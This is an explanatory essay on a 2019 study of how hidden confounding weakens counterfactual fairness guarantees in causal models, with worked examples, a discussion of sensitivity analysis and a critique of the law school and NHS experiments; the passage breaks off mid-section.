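# Adrian Weller and colleagues on counterfactual fairness under unmeasured confounding (2019)

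## Counterfactual fairness and the causal model it assumes, 2017 to 2018

An automated prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another protected group, such as another race or sex. Nobody can observe how an applicant would have fared as a member of another race, so the criterion needs a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about how race affects everything else in the applicant's file. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), Niki Kilbertus, Philip Ball, Matt Kusner, Adrian Weller and Ricardo Silva examined how the fairness guarantee is affected when that model leaves out a hidden common cause of two of its variables. They also gave a way to compute the largest unfairness that a given amount of hidden influence could produce.

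An error in the causal model can harm anyone whom an algorithm scores for a university place, a loan or bail. With the wrong model, a law school could adopt a predictor that passes the test for counterfactual fairness and still marks applicants down for their race. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, warns that a classifier built on false causal assumptions will be unfair once it is in use. A rejected applicant is unlikely to be able to show this, because the school's data may not reveal the mistake.

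### A causal model of law school grades

The running example in this research comes from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. A school wants to predict an applicant's first-year average grade, Y, from their college grade-point average, G, and their admission test score, L. Race, A, is the protected attribute, a characteristic that predictions should not unfairly depend on. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that race affects both G and L, and that G affects L.

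A structural causal model turns such assumptions into equations. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything that influences the variable and is not among its listed causes. In an additive noise model, the type that the 2019 paper uses, the error term is simply added on:

G = f(A) + ε_G

L = h(A, G) + ε_L

The functions f and h may be curved, and the error terms are assumed to follow a normal distribution. Calling these terms "noise" is misleading because, as Kilbertus explains in the thesis, they are more than measurement error. They combine every unrecorded influence on a student's grades, which could include effort, aptitude and good teaching, so they can predict later performance well.

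### The definition and how to compute it

The criterion itself comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction a person would receive if A had the value a, and X for the other recorded facts about them. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a, every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′,

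P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides of the formula describe the same person, with the same error terms. The formula does not compare a Black applicant with a white applicant who has the same test score. Those two may differ a great deal, because one may have had to overcome more to reach that score. Some scholars doubt that race can be a cause. Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing A" is shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, some of which experimenters already make, such as when they randomise the names on job applications.

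In an additive noise model the counterfactual takes four steps to compute:

1. Fit the equations to the data.
2. Use the fitted equations to recover each person's error terms.
3. Replace A with the other value in every equation.
4. Recompute everything that A affects, directly or indirectly, and then the prediction.

As an invented example, let A be 1 for a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and suppose that step 1 gives G = 3.2 − 0.4A + ε_G and L = 10 + 8G − 2A + ε_L. For an applicant with A = 1, G = 3.0 and L = 33, the equations predict a G of 2.8 and, given the actual G, an L of 32, so the error terms are 0.2 and 1. Changing A to 0 while keeping the error terms fixed raises G to 3.4 and L to 38.2. A predictor that uses G and L will usually give a higher prediction after this change, which makes it unfair. A predictor that uses only the error terms will give the same prediction,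 because its inputs are still 0.2 and 1.

Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that any function of variables that A does not affect is counterfactually fair, because switching A leaves all its inputs unchanged. In principle a school could use recorded facts that race does not affect, but the researchers found none for law school applicants, which left only the error terms. Using only these made predictions moderately less accurate. On held-out students, the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a miss, was 0.918 for a predictor that used only error terms and 0.873 for one that used everything, including race and sex.

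Deleting race from the data does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. In an example from the 2017 paper, aggressive driving U causes both accidents Y and a preference for red cars X, while race A affects only the preference for red cars (X = αA + βU and Y = γU). An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone charges one race more because its members are more likely to prefer red cars. If the insurer adds race to the regression, the effect of race on car colour cancels out, so the prediction equals γU and is fair. This result depends on the causal model, which someone has to specify. Suppose a police department is predicting arrests, and X is a neighbourhood where heavier policing leads directly to more arrests. A regression on X and A is then unfair.

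### What the data cannot show

Kusner and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even for a researcher who can run experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) added that a notion of fairness that conflicts with the real causal relationships can lead to misleading and undesirable outcomes.

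Unmeasured confounding, in which two variables share a hidden cause, is one common way to get the model wrong. For example, skill at sitting exams might raise both college grades and the admission test score. If the model has no variable for that skill, its influence ends up in both error terms, which then tend to rise and fall together. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore represent unmeasured confounding as a correlation between error terms. The usual model sets that correlation to zero.

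Why not estimate the correlation instead? Return to the invented equations, and suppose that exam skill ties the two error terms together so that ε_L = 2ε_G + η, where η is an independent remainder. Since ε_G = G − 3.2 + 0.4A, one can substitute it into the equation for L and obtain

L = 3.6 + 10G − 1.2A + η.

This equation has an independent error term and generates the same records of A, G and L as the original. In the original, one extra grade point adds 8 points to the test score and race directly lowers it by 2. In the rewritten version, the figures are 10 and 1.2, and there is no hidden cause. Data on more students could not help to choose between the two versions, but outside knowledge sometimes can. If the school knew that race had no direct effect on the test score, a linear model would determine the correlation. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the data cannot determine it without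 such knowledge.

The proof of fairness assumes that the model's equations are correct. Weller and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that if the equations are wrong, the recovered error terms may not be independent of A, so a predictor built on them may be unfair. How unfair it is, if at all, depends on the form of the equations and on which variables the hidden cause affects.

The 2019 paper also made the problem sharper. The additive model that Kusner and colleagues fitted to the law school data has no arrow from G to L and allows the error terms to correlate. The 2019 version adds the arrow, and the predictor's causal model now has to assume that the error terms are independent.

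### Hedging between rival models

From the start, the standard complaint about counterfactual fairness concerned the causal model it assumes. In a published review of a paper that tried to relax this requirement, a reviewer for the machine learning conference NIPS (2017) wrote that the primary criticism of causal fairness was the need to believe an assumed model completely. In the same year as the original definition, Russell, Kusner and colleagues proposed in *When Worlds Collide* that a school unsure which of several causal models is correct should train one predictor to be approximately fair under all of them.

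"Approximately" means that switching A may move a prediction by no more than a chosen tolerance. For models with random parts, the limit must hold with a chosen probability. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for every candidate model under which a prediction moves too far. The definition allows a tolerance because every model implies its own counterfactuals, and each of these adds a constraint. As the number of models grows, only a predictor that gives everybody the same score can satisfy all the constraints exactly. With normally distributed error terms, two models can be enough for this to happen. Russell and colleagues considered averaging over the models by probability but rejected it because the averaged prediction could be badly unfair under one model or even under all of them.

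Their experiments used two models per dataset. For the law school data, one model had a separate additive error term for each of the three grades, and in the other a single hidden variable, "knowledge", influenced all three. For records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, the two models differed in whether they included certain arrows. The method worked as intended. When they tightened the tolerance, the predictor became fairer across both models but less accurate.

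A NIPS reviewer asked where the list of models comes from, objecting that researchers who do not know the true model rarely have a set of fully specified alternatives either. Hidden confounding makes this objection more serious because the strength of the confounding can take any value in a continuous range, and two models cover only two of those values.

### Sensitivity analysis, from smoking to fairness

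Medical statisticians had faced the same problem in the 1950s. Smokers developed lung cancer far more often than nonsmokers, and in 1958 the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the habit and the disease. No study at the time could measure such a gene. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues responded in 1959 with a sensitivity analysis, which computes how a conclusion changes as one relaxes an untestable assumption by stated amounts. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls this the first and arguably most successful use of the method.

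The argument needs only a little algebra. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene multiplies the risk of cancer by R. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of nonsmokers carry the gene, the risk among smokers divided by the risk among nonsmokers is

(1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1)).

This ratio stays below p₁/p₀ however large R becomes. The observed ratio was 9, according to *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021), so the gene would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. If one nonsmoker in ten carried it, more than nine smokers in ten would have to. Cornfield and colleagues judged that implausible. Geneticists later found variants on chromosome 15 that do affect both smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher's guess was partly right. But *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) reports that two copies of the variant multiply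 the odds of cancer at a fixed level of smoking by only 1.7, which is far too little to account for the association.

Paul Rosenbaum later put this reasoning into an explicit statistical framework. His 1987 model is still the standard choice for studies that match each smoker with a similar nonsmoker, according to *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026). In the smoking data Rosenbaum analysed, 122 pairs had exactly one member who died of lung cancer, and in 110 of them it was the smoker.

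Kilbertus and colleagues reduce the tradition to four steps. The analyst chooses a strength for the hidden cause's contribution to the treatment, the outcome or both. With that strength fixed, the analyst estimates the average effect of the treatment. The analyst repeats this over a range of strengths to find how much hidden confounding it would take to make the effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Finally, an expert judges whether confounding that strong is plausible, and if it is not, the analyst accepts the effect as real. Fixing the strength makes the calculation possible because the data can then determine the other parameters, and no one has to assign a probability to each strength.

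The conclusion depends on the expert's judgment in the last step. Cornfield was studying an effect so large that a confounder would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain it, and few candidates could be. An expert asked whether exam skill could produce a correlation of 0.3 between two error terms has no comparably large effect to rely on.

*Fairness in Machine Learning with Causal Reasoning* (Ball, 2018), a master's thesis at Cambridge, identified two obstacles to applying the method to fairness. First, counterfactual fairness had no equivalent to the average treatment effect, the natural quantity to track in medical studies. Second, the causal arrows run differently, since a patient's characteristics influence which treatment they get, whereas race influences an applicant's other characteristics. Ball's remedy was a new measure, counterfactual unfairness (CFU), of how far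 predictions move when A changes. The 2019 paper kept the name but changed the formula.

### Adrian Weller's part

Ball's supervisor was Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute. In the acknowledgements, Ball credits him with helping decide which questions to pursue, and says that discussions with Kilbertus, Russell, Kusner and Silva were instrumental to the project's direction. Weller also advised Kilbertus on his Cambridge doctorate, which Carl Rasmussen supervised. Kilbertus thanks Weller for introducing him to Kusner and Silva, who had co-written the original definition and *When Worlds Collide*. The acknowledgements in the 2017 paper on counterfactual fairness already included thanks to Weller for "insightful feedback". Weller thus connected both students with the researchers whose criterion they later tested. The 2019 paper's five authors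 signed it jointly and did not specify who contributed what, so its claims belong to all of them.

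## How the 2019 method measures the effect of hidden confounding

Suppose a law school has built a predictor from error terms alone, but a hidden cause such as exam skill may link those terms. Kilbertus and colleagues use two causal models to work out how unfair the predictor could be. The first is the model the school believes is correct and uses to build its predictor. With the second, which includes the hidden link, they calculate the grades each applicant would have had as a member of another group. They measure unfairness by how much the predictions then change.

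### Model A and Model B

Model A is the model the school believes is correct, here the law school equations with independent error terms. Model B has the same variables, arrows and types of equation, but its error terms ε_G and ε_L have correlation p. If their standard deviations are s_G and s_L, their covariance is p·s_G·s_L. When p is zero, Model B is the same as Model A.

For the test, the analyst treats Model B as true, without having to believe that it is. The analyst chooses the correlation p, then fits the rest of Model B to the school's records. The confounding budget, p_max, is the largest correlation the analyst is willing to consider.

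If exam skill accounted for 30% of the unexplained variation in college grades and 30% of that in test scores, and nothing else linked the two, the correlation between their error terms, p, would be 0.3. A hidden cause that raised one measure and lowered the other would make p negative.

Model B relaxes only the assumption that there is no hidden confounding. Kilbertus notes in the thesis that hidden confounding is one of many ways a causal model can be wrong, and that the method still assumes the arrows between recorded variables are correct. It also assumes the form of the equations is correct.

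### The two-variable procedure

The first half of the procedure builds the predictor as the school would:

1. Fit Model A's equations for G and L to the records.
2. Subtract the fitted values from the actual grades. The differences, or residuals, are Model A's estimates of each person's error terms.
3. Train a predictor of first-year grades that takes only these residuals as inputs.

For step 1, Kilbertus and colleagues use penalised maximum likelihood. Write r_i for the pair of residuals of person i, S for the covariance matrix of the error terms, w for the weights in the equations and n for the number of people. The fit minimises

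(sum over all i of r_iᵀ S⁻¹ r_i) + λ‖w‖² + n log det S.

The first term measures the misses relative to their expected spread. The last term penalizes a large spread, so that the fit cannot offset large misses just by assuming a huge one. The middle term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero to keep curved equations from fitting noise in the data. The equations can curve because their inputs may include squares and higher powers of the causes. They are still linear in the weights, so a formula gives the best weights for any given S.

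If Model A is correct, the predictor from step 3 is counterfactually fair. The second half of the procedure tests it against Model B:

1. Fix p and fit Model B to the same records with the same criterion. The program alternates between solving for the weights and adjusting the standard deviations.
2. Compute each person's residuals under Model B.
3. Change A to the other value, keep the Model B residuals fixed, and recompute the grades in causal order. The new G comes first, because the new L depends on it.
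4. Put the new A, G and L through Model A's equations to get a second set of Model A residuals.
5. Feed both sets of Model A residuals to the predictor and compare its outputs.

Step 4 goes back to Model A because that is the only model the school has. If the applicant had belonged to the other group, and the world worked as Model B describes, the school would have received the new grades and processed them with its usual equations. This returns the original residuals and leaves the prediction unchanged if Model A is correct, but both can change if it is wrong.

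Counterfactual unfairness (CFU) is the average squared change. With ε̂_i for person i's original Model A residuals, ε̂′_i for the residuals after the switch, and Ŷ for the predictor,

CFU = (1/n) × sum over all i of (Ŷ(ε̂_i) − Ŷ(ε̂′_i))².

CFU is measured in squared grade points, so a value of 0.04 corresponds to a typical change of 0.2 grade points. Averaging hides how the changes are distributed, which matters for fairness. A CFU of 0.01 could mean that every prediction moves by 0.1, or that one prediction in a hundred moves by one point and the rest do not move. Squaring also removes the sign, so CFU does not show which group the predictor favours.

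Ball's earlier version of CFU divided the total absolute change in predictions by the total absolute change in the true outcomes, so a fair predictor scored near 0 and one that reproduced all the unfairness in the data scored near 1. But the denominator requires each person's outcome in both worlds, which Ball could obtain only by simulating the data. The 2019 formula needs only predictions, so it works on real records but lacks that scale. Kilbertus and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to decide what counts as a bad CFU. They suggest the unfairness of a predictor that ignores the causal graph as one benchmark.

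An analyst can choose a budget and find the worst CFU within it. Repeating this for many budgets produces a curve that shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. Alternatively, the analyst can start from a CFU that the school would find unacceptable and find the smallest budget at which the worst case reaches it. Experts then judge whether hidden confounding of that strength is plausible, as they do in the medical studies.

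Kilbertus and colleagues state without proof that, for two variables, the worst CFU within a budget occurs exactly at p = p_max, so one fit per budget is enough. An analyst who doubts this can compute the CFU at a range of correlations up to the budget, including negative ones, and take the highest value. This takes little computation because only one correlation varies.

The procedure needs only a small change for path-specific fairness, which lets A influence the prediction along some causal paths but not others. Suppose race affects one feature, U, in a way the school considers unfair and another feature, F, in a way it considers fair. The predictor then uses the error term of U and the recorded value of F, so Model A has to estimate an error term only for U.

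### Three or more variables

Trying every combination of correlations soon becomes impossible as variables are added. Three variables have three pairs of error terms, so testing 20 values for each correlation takes 8,000 fits of Model B. Five variables have ten pairs and would need about 10 trillion fits.

A tempting shortcut is to set every correlation to p_max, on the reasoning that the most confounding must do the most damage. Kilbertus and colleagues show that this can fail because the resulting matrix may not be a possible correlation matrix. Their example has three error terms. The first may correlate with each of the others, but the analyst knows that the second and third are uncorrelated:

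```
1      p_max  p_max
p_max  1      0
p_max  0      1
```

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1, 1 + √2·p_max and 1 − √2·p_max. A correlation matrix cannot have a negative eigenvalue, because some weighted sum of the error terms would then have a negative variance. The matrix is therefore invalid when p_max exceeds 1/√2 (about 0.71).

This can also be shown without eigenvalues. An error term with a correlation of 0.8 with the first one explains 64% of its variance. Two such terms that are uncorrelated with each other would together explain 128%, which is impossible. If one error term has the same correlation with each of m − 1 others, and those others are mutually uncorrelated, the correlation cannot exceed 1/√(m − 1). This limit falls as m grows, and is 0.5 for five error terms.

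The second tool therefore searches for the correlation matrix P that maximizes the CFU, subject to three rules: the diagonal entries equal 1, no other entry exceeds p_max in absolute value, and any pair known to be unconfounded has an entry of zero. Once P is fixed, maximum likelihood determines the rest of Model B, so the CFU depends on P alone.

To avoid handling the limits separately, Kilbertus and colleagues build them into a formula. They call its free matrix L, but M keeps it apart from the test score:

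P = I + p_max (J − I) ∘ tanh(MMᵀ).

I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and tanh and the multiplication ∘ work entry by entry. MMᵀ is symmetric, so P is too. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and multiplying by p_max brings that value within the budget. J − I has zeros on its diagonal, so adding I makes the diagonal entries of P exactly 1.

The search can now change the entries of M freely. It starts from a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small random numbers below it. At each step, the program draws a batch of people, fits Model B with the current P, and computes the CFU. It then uses automatic differentiation, the technique that also trains neural networks, to calculate how a small change in each entry of M would affect the CFU, and uses gradient ascent to move M in the direction that raises the CFU. Model A and the predictor stay fixed, but the program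 must refit Model B at every step, so speeding up that fit would save the most computing time.

M needs a different form when some pairs of variables must stay uncorrelated. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest giving it one column for each clique, a group of variables in which every pair may be confounded. A variable has nonzero entries only in the columns for cliques it belongs to. In the three-variable example, the cliques are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The second and third variables share no clique, so their entry in MMᵀ is zero and remains zero after tanh is applied. The paper's experiments do not use this version.

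The formula does not guarantee that P is a valid correlation matrix, as Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge. MMᵀ never has a negative eigenvalue, but applying tanh to each entry and replacing the diagonal can create one. For example, with a budget of 0.6, three long rows of M at 120 degrees to each other give three correlations of almost exactly −0.6. The sum of three error terms with unit variance would then have a variance of about 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, which is impossible. The determinant of P is also negative, so the logarithm in the fitting criterion is undefined. For three variables, this cannot happen at budgets up to 0.5, because the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row then add up to no more than the 1 on the diagonal. For m variables, the safe limit is 1/(m − 1), which shrinks quickly as variables are added.

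The search may also miss the worst case, which the tool is meant to warn about. Even with a linear predictor, the problem is not convex, so gradient ascent can stop at a local peak that is not the highest. Kilbertus and colleagues leave open whether another search method would do better. If a CFU from this tool comes from a valid matrix, the assumed confounding could produce that level of unfairness, but the true maximum may be higher.

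### A case where the coefficients are wrong and the CFU is zero

A hidden cause can distort Model A's coefficients without making its predictor unfair, as a small example shows. The calculation follows from the paper's equations, but Kilbertus and colleagues do not report it.

Let the truth be a Model B with

G = A + ε_G

L = 2A + 3G + ε_L,

where both error terms have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.5, and A is independent of them. The numbers are invented and have no units. A correlation of 0.5 means that ε_L = 0.5ε_G + η, where η is independent of ε_G and A. Since ε_G = G − A, the second equation becomes

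L = 2A + 3G + 0.5(G − A) + η = 1.5A + 3.5G + η.

Model A assumes independent error terms, so even with plenty of data it estimates the coefficients in the equation for L as 1.5 and 3.5, when the true values are 2 and 3. It estimates the equation for G correctly.

Now take a person with A = 0, ε_G = 1 and ε_L = 0, and change A to 1 according to the true equations:

| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
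| G = A + ε_G | 1 | 2 |
| L = 2A + 3G + ε_L | 3 | 8 |
| Model A's residual for G: G − A | 1 | 1 |
| Model A's residual for L: L − 1.5A − 3.5G | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The test score rises from 3 to 8, but both residuals stay the same, so a predictor that uses only the residuals gives the same prediction. This is true for every other person, so the CFU is zero.

Model A understates the direct effect of A on L by 0.5 and overstates the effect of G by 0.5. Changing A from 0 to 1 also raises G by 1, so the first error adds 0.5 to the residual, the second subtracts 0.5, and the two cancel.

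This is no accident of the chosen numbers. Return to the general equations G = f(A) + ε_G and L = h(A, G) + ε_L. Regressing L on A and G picks up the true function h plus whatever A and G reveal about ε_L. They reveal ε_G, which equals G − f(A), and for normally distributed error terms the best guess of ε_L is then p(s_L/s_G)ε_G. Model A absorbs this guess into its equation for L, which leaves the residual

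ε_L − p(s_L/s_G)ε_G.

The residual depends only on the true error terms, which changing A does not affect, so the residual stays the same. In the example, the formula gives 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, as in the table. A linear predictor loses no accuracy, because it can recover ε_L by adding half of the first residual to the second.

The result requires four conditions. The weights must be fitted without a penalty. A must be independent of the error terms, so no hidden cause may link race to the grades. Model A must include every arrow, even one from A to L whose true effect is zero, because the regression needs that term to absorb the shift. Model A's functions must also be flexible enough to represent the shift, p(s_L/s_G)(G − f(A)). Linear functions meet this condition, as do polynomial ones if A has only two values.

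When these conditions hold, the two-variable tool should return a CFU of zero at every p between −1 and 1. Model B then fits the records equally well at every p, and its equation for L differs from Model A's by exactly the shift that cancels. The argument extends to longer chains of variables if each variable has arrows to all later ones and the equations are flexible enough. Each Model A residual is then a true error term minus the part that the earlier error terms predict.

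The 2019 paper is right in general that the recovered error terms may depend on A, but a correlation between the error terms of G and L is not enough to cause this. Ball came close to this point in a 2018 thesis, observing that a hidden confounder reduces accuracy but not fairness if A does not influence it. The thesis explained in words that such a confounder only adds noise.

The published procedure does not meet the first condition, because it applies the ridge penalty when fitting both models. Model B's weights differ from Model A's, so the penalty shrinks them differently and the two mistakes no longer cancel exactly. The tool can then report some unfairness even where the unpenalised equations imply none.

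## What the experiments found, 2018 to 2021

Ball's 2018 thesis measured counterfactual unfairness (CFU) on simulated people, and the 2019 paper measured it on two real surveys. In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations and so knows what each person's features and outcome are under their actual value of A and would be under the other value. Ball could therefore build a predictor from a wrong causal graph and measure directly how unfair it was.

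### Wrong arrows in simulated data

Ball trained each predictor on 10,000 simulated people, tested it on 4,000 more, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The thesis uses Ball's earlier version of CFU, which runs from 0 (fair) to about 1 (as unfair as the data).

In the first true graph, A affects two features, M and L, and M also affects L. The outcome Y depends on A and L. The wrong graph left out the arrow from A to L. CFU tended to rise as Ball increased the strength of that arrow, ζ, from 0 to 10. Without the arrow, the fitted equation for L has no term for A's direct effect, so the estimated error term absorbs it and becomes roughly u_L + ζA. A predictor that uses only error terms therefore still depends on A. The increase in CFU was smaller when A strongly affected M, because M could serve as a proxy for A in the regression.

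Leaving out the arrow from feature M to feature L did much less harm. This is expected in any linear model where A is independent of the error terms, because every feature is then a multiple of A plus a part that A does not affect. Every residual therefore has the same form. If the regression includes A, least squares makes the residual uncorrelated with A, so its multiple of A must be zero. Switching A then leaves the residual unchanged, even if other arrows are missing.

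To test the effect of extra arrows, Ball simulated a chain of up to eight features in which A affected only the last one, and fitted a graph with arrows from A to all of them. Unfairness became significant once the chain had more than about five features. The fit can give false arrows a weight of zero, but random variation in the sample gave each one a small weight, and the chain magnified these errors. Each feature is a multiple of the one before it, so with a multiplier of 2 and eight features, the first error term reaches Y multiplied by 2⁸, or 256. With a multiplier of 6, the factor is about 1.7 million, and Ball describes the resulting predictions as "vastly unfair".

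A later experiment in the thesis compared both kinds of mistake on the same data. The data had five groups of ten features, and A affected the last three groups.

| Predictor | CFU | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 0.000 | 160.614 |
| All recorded data, including A | 1.002 | 0.622 |
| True error terms | 0.000 | 2.755 |
| Error terms from the right graph | 0.004 | 2.861 |
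| Error terms from a graph with extra arrows | 0.164 | 2.442 |
| Error terms from a graph with missing arrows | 0.659 | 1.431 |
| Trained to be fair under both wrong graphs | 0.162 | 4.595 |

The wrong graphs gave more accurate predictions than the right one, because information about A leaked into the error terms and A helps predict Y. A school that chose its causal graph by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with missing arrows, which was the least fair of the three.

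The last row tests the 2017 proposal to hedge between rival causal models. The hedged predictor was almost perfectly fair under the counterfactuals of the two candidate graphs, with CFUs of 0.003 and 0.001. But both graphs were wrong, so hedging did little good. The predictor's true CFU was 0.162, hardly better than using only the graph with extra arrows, and its error was nearly twice as large.

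### A hidden cause that depends on A

Ball also simulated a hidden confounder, H. In the thesis's example, A is race, the features are four test scores, Y is a university admission score, and H is whether the applicant went to a private or state school. H equals 1 with probability 0.25 when A is 0 and 0.75 when A is 1. H raises two scores, lowers the other two by the same amount, and affects Y directly. The wrong graph left out H but kept every arrow between recorded variables, so a missing arrow from A to the scores could not explain the unfairness.

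Strong confounding made the predictions substantially unfair. Let w be the strength of H's effect on a score that it raises, and take a person with A = 1. It follows from Ball's equations that switching A to 0 changes the estimated error term for that score by

w(h′ − h + 0.5),

where h and h′ are the person's values of H before and after the switch. If H stays the same, the error term rises by 0.5w. If H drops from 1 to 0, it falls by 0.5w. The regression removes the average difference that H makes between the two groups, which is 0.5w, but no individual experiences exactly that average. The errors cancel across the population and remain for every person in it, and counterfactual fairness is a promise to each person.

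CFU was zero when H had no effect on the scores, and also when H had no direct effect on Y. The second result depends on the signs Ball chose. Y depends on the sum of the four scores, and H cancels out of that sum because it raises two and lowers two. If H raised all four, it would affect Y through them, and the predictor would be unfair even if H had no direct effect on Y.

In an appendix, Ball gave the causal model access to H, and CFU was zero at every setting, so recording the school type would have solved the problem. But A affects H in this simulation, whereas the 2019 paper represents confounding as a correlation between error terms that A does not affect. Ball's result therefore does not measure how much harm the 2019 paper's kind of confounding does.

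### The law school and NHS studies

The true counterfactuals are unknown for real records, so Kilbertus and colleagues used Model B in their place. They began with the law school data and the two-variable tool. They used polynomials for the college grade and test score equations and for the predictor of first-year grades. They chose the degree of the polynomials and the strength of the ridge penalty by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to four-fifths of the data and tests it on the rest.

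They then varied the correlation p between −1 and 1 and plotted the CFU without listing its values. The CFU should be zero at p = 0, apart from numerical error. It jumped as p moved above zero, stayed roughly level from about 0.1 to 0.9, and rose again near 1. Negative correlations produced less unfairness, which they considered a property of this dataset.

The second study used the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Kilbertus and colleagues averaged related answers into indices of satisfaction with the organisation, the manager and the job, and predicted a fourth index, overall health. In their causal graph, race affects all three satisfaction indices, satisfaction with the organisation affects the other two, and satisfaction with the manager affects job satisfaction. Any pair of the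 three error terms could be correlated, so the researchers needed the gradient search. The resulting curve had a similar shape, with an early increase, a plateau and a small final rise.

Kilbertus and colleagues suspected that slight misspecification caused the early jump and that numerical instability caused the final rise.

If the plateau is real, it makes the method less useful. If a correlation of 0.1 reduces fairness about as much as one of 0.9, it hardly matters which values in between an expert finds plausible. A hidden cause that explained a tenth of the unexplained variation in both college grades and test scores would be enough to reach the plateau, and few experts could rule that out.

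### Are the fair predictors fairer than ordinary ones?

In both studies, the fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than two ordinary predictors at every level of confounding tested, which is the paper's most reassuring result. One ordinary predictor used all the recorded data, including race, and the other used everything except race.

However, the scores measure different things. The fair predictor's score is how far its output moves, according to Model B, when race changes. For each baseline, Kilbertus and colleagues calculated the average squared distance between its prediction and the fair predictor's prediction for the same person, without changing anyone's race. They reasoned that what matters in practice is how far predictions deviate from those that satisfy a fairness criterion.

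The baseline measure, the distance between a predictor's scores and the fair predictor's scores, is a poor measure of unfairness. If a school gave every applicant the same score, changing an applicant's race would never change the score, so the true counterfactual unfairness (CFU) would be zero. But the constant score would still differ from the fair predictor's varied scores, and the baseline measure would count the whole difference as unfairness.

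In the simplest case, with linear equations and no penalties, the published measure would understate the unfairness of the baseline that includes race at least fourfold. Let q be the share of people with A = 1, and b the difference between the two groups' average first-year grades. The baseline and the fair predictor give the same weights to the error terms, and their predictions differ only by b(A − q). The published measure is the average squared distance between them, b²q(1 − q), which is never more than b²/4. Changing a person's race moves the baseline's prediction by b, so its CFU is b². Correcting the comparison would therefore strengthen the paper's conclusion in this case.

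In an earlier thesis, Ball had already made a like-for-like comparison on simulated students, using equations fitted to the real law school data to generate equal numbers of Black and white students. On Ball's scale, the CFU was 1.007 for a predictor with all the data, 0.839 for one without the protected attributes, and 0.005 for one that used only error terms. This ranking is therefore probably right when the graph is right and A does not affect the hidden cause. It does not always hold, however. In Ball's long chains with extra arrows, a supposedly fair predictor can be far less fair than one that uses race openly if the multiplier is large enough.

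### Why do the curves rise at all?

In both studies the graph is complete, meaning that race affects every feature and each feature affects all later ones. CFU should then be zero at every correlation, according to the calculation in which the errors in Model A's coefficients cancel. Ball's simulation for the table above came close to this, with a CFU of only 0.004 under the right graph even though the error terms had pairwise correlations of 0.5. The calculation predicts this if Ball fitted each equation separately, as in the thesis's law school model.

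The ridge penalty is one possible cause of the difference, because it stops the errors from cancelling exactly. Its effect should depend on the gap between the coefficients of Models A and B. For a given set of records, that gap is proportional to p/√(1 − p²), which is about 0.10 at p = 0.1, 2.1 at p = 0.9 and 7.0 at p = 0.99. A larger gap should generally leave a larger mismatch, so the curve should climb throughout and steepen near 1. The penalty could explain the final rise, but it does not obviously explain a plateau.

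Numerical error is also most plausible near p = 1. Fitting Model B involves dividing by 1 − p², which is 0.02 at p = 0.99. At p = 0.1 it is 0.99, so the early jump needs another explanation. In the NHS study, the search method may have contributed. To save time, Kilbertus and colleagues started each search from the correlation matrix found for the previous budget, so a search that stopped at a poor local maximum could have given the next one a bad starting point.

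A third possible explanation is that the polynomials were too limited to absorb the shift between the two models. That seems less likely if race has only two values, as the published algorithm assumes.

Weller and colleagues suspect that misspecification caused the jump, but this is hard to assess because the word can mean several things. If it means that the equations describe real students badly, it cannot explain the jump on its own, because the tool fits both models to the same records and compares them only with each other. Without a penalty, and with flexible enough equations, the errors cancel even if both models describe reality poorly.

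The published text is not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct. The researchers released their code, so a simple test would be to rerun the law school study with the penalty set to zero. If the curve fell to zero, the penalty would be responsible for the reported unfairness, and the study would provide little evidence about hidden confounding.

In the 2021 thesis, Kilbertus removed the suggestion that misspecification caused the early jump and offered no other explanation. On the final rise, he wrote only that numerical instability cannot be excluded at correlations of 0.9 or more. He changed the NHS graph's caption to call it "assumed to be true", but still described it as a ground-truth graph in the main text. In the conclusion, he also stated that the approach covers one specific type of hidden confounding and assumes a certain form for the equations. He left the comparison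 with the two baselines unchanged.

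## Which hidden causes break the guarantee, and the research from 2022 to 2026

A counterfactually fair predictor can remain just as fair when a hidden cause links only college grades and test scores. The guarantee breaks more easily when the hidden cause is also linked to the protected attribute, A, or when the school forbids only some of A's effects. Much of the later research concerns hidden links to A, which the 2019 method does not cover.

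### A hidden cause shared by A and the grades

Suppose the district where a family lives is related to both race (A) and college grades (G), and the school has no record of the district. In this invented example, changing a person's A from 0 to 1 would raise their G by 1. People with A = 1 also tend to live in better districts, which raises their average G by another 0.5. The school observes a gap of 1.5 between the two groups, so its fitted equation puts the effect of A at 1.5 instead of 1.

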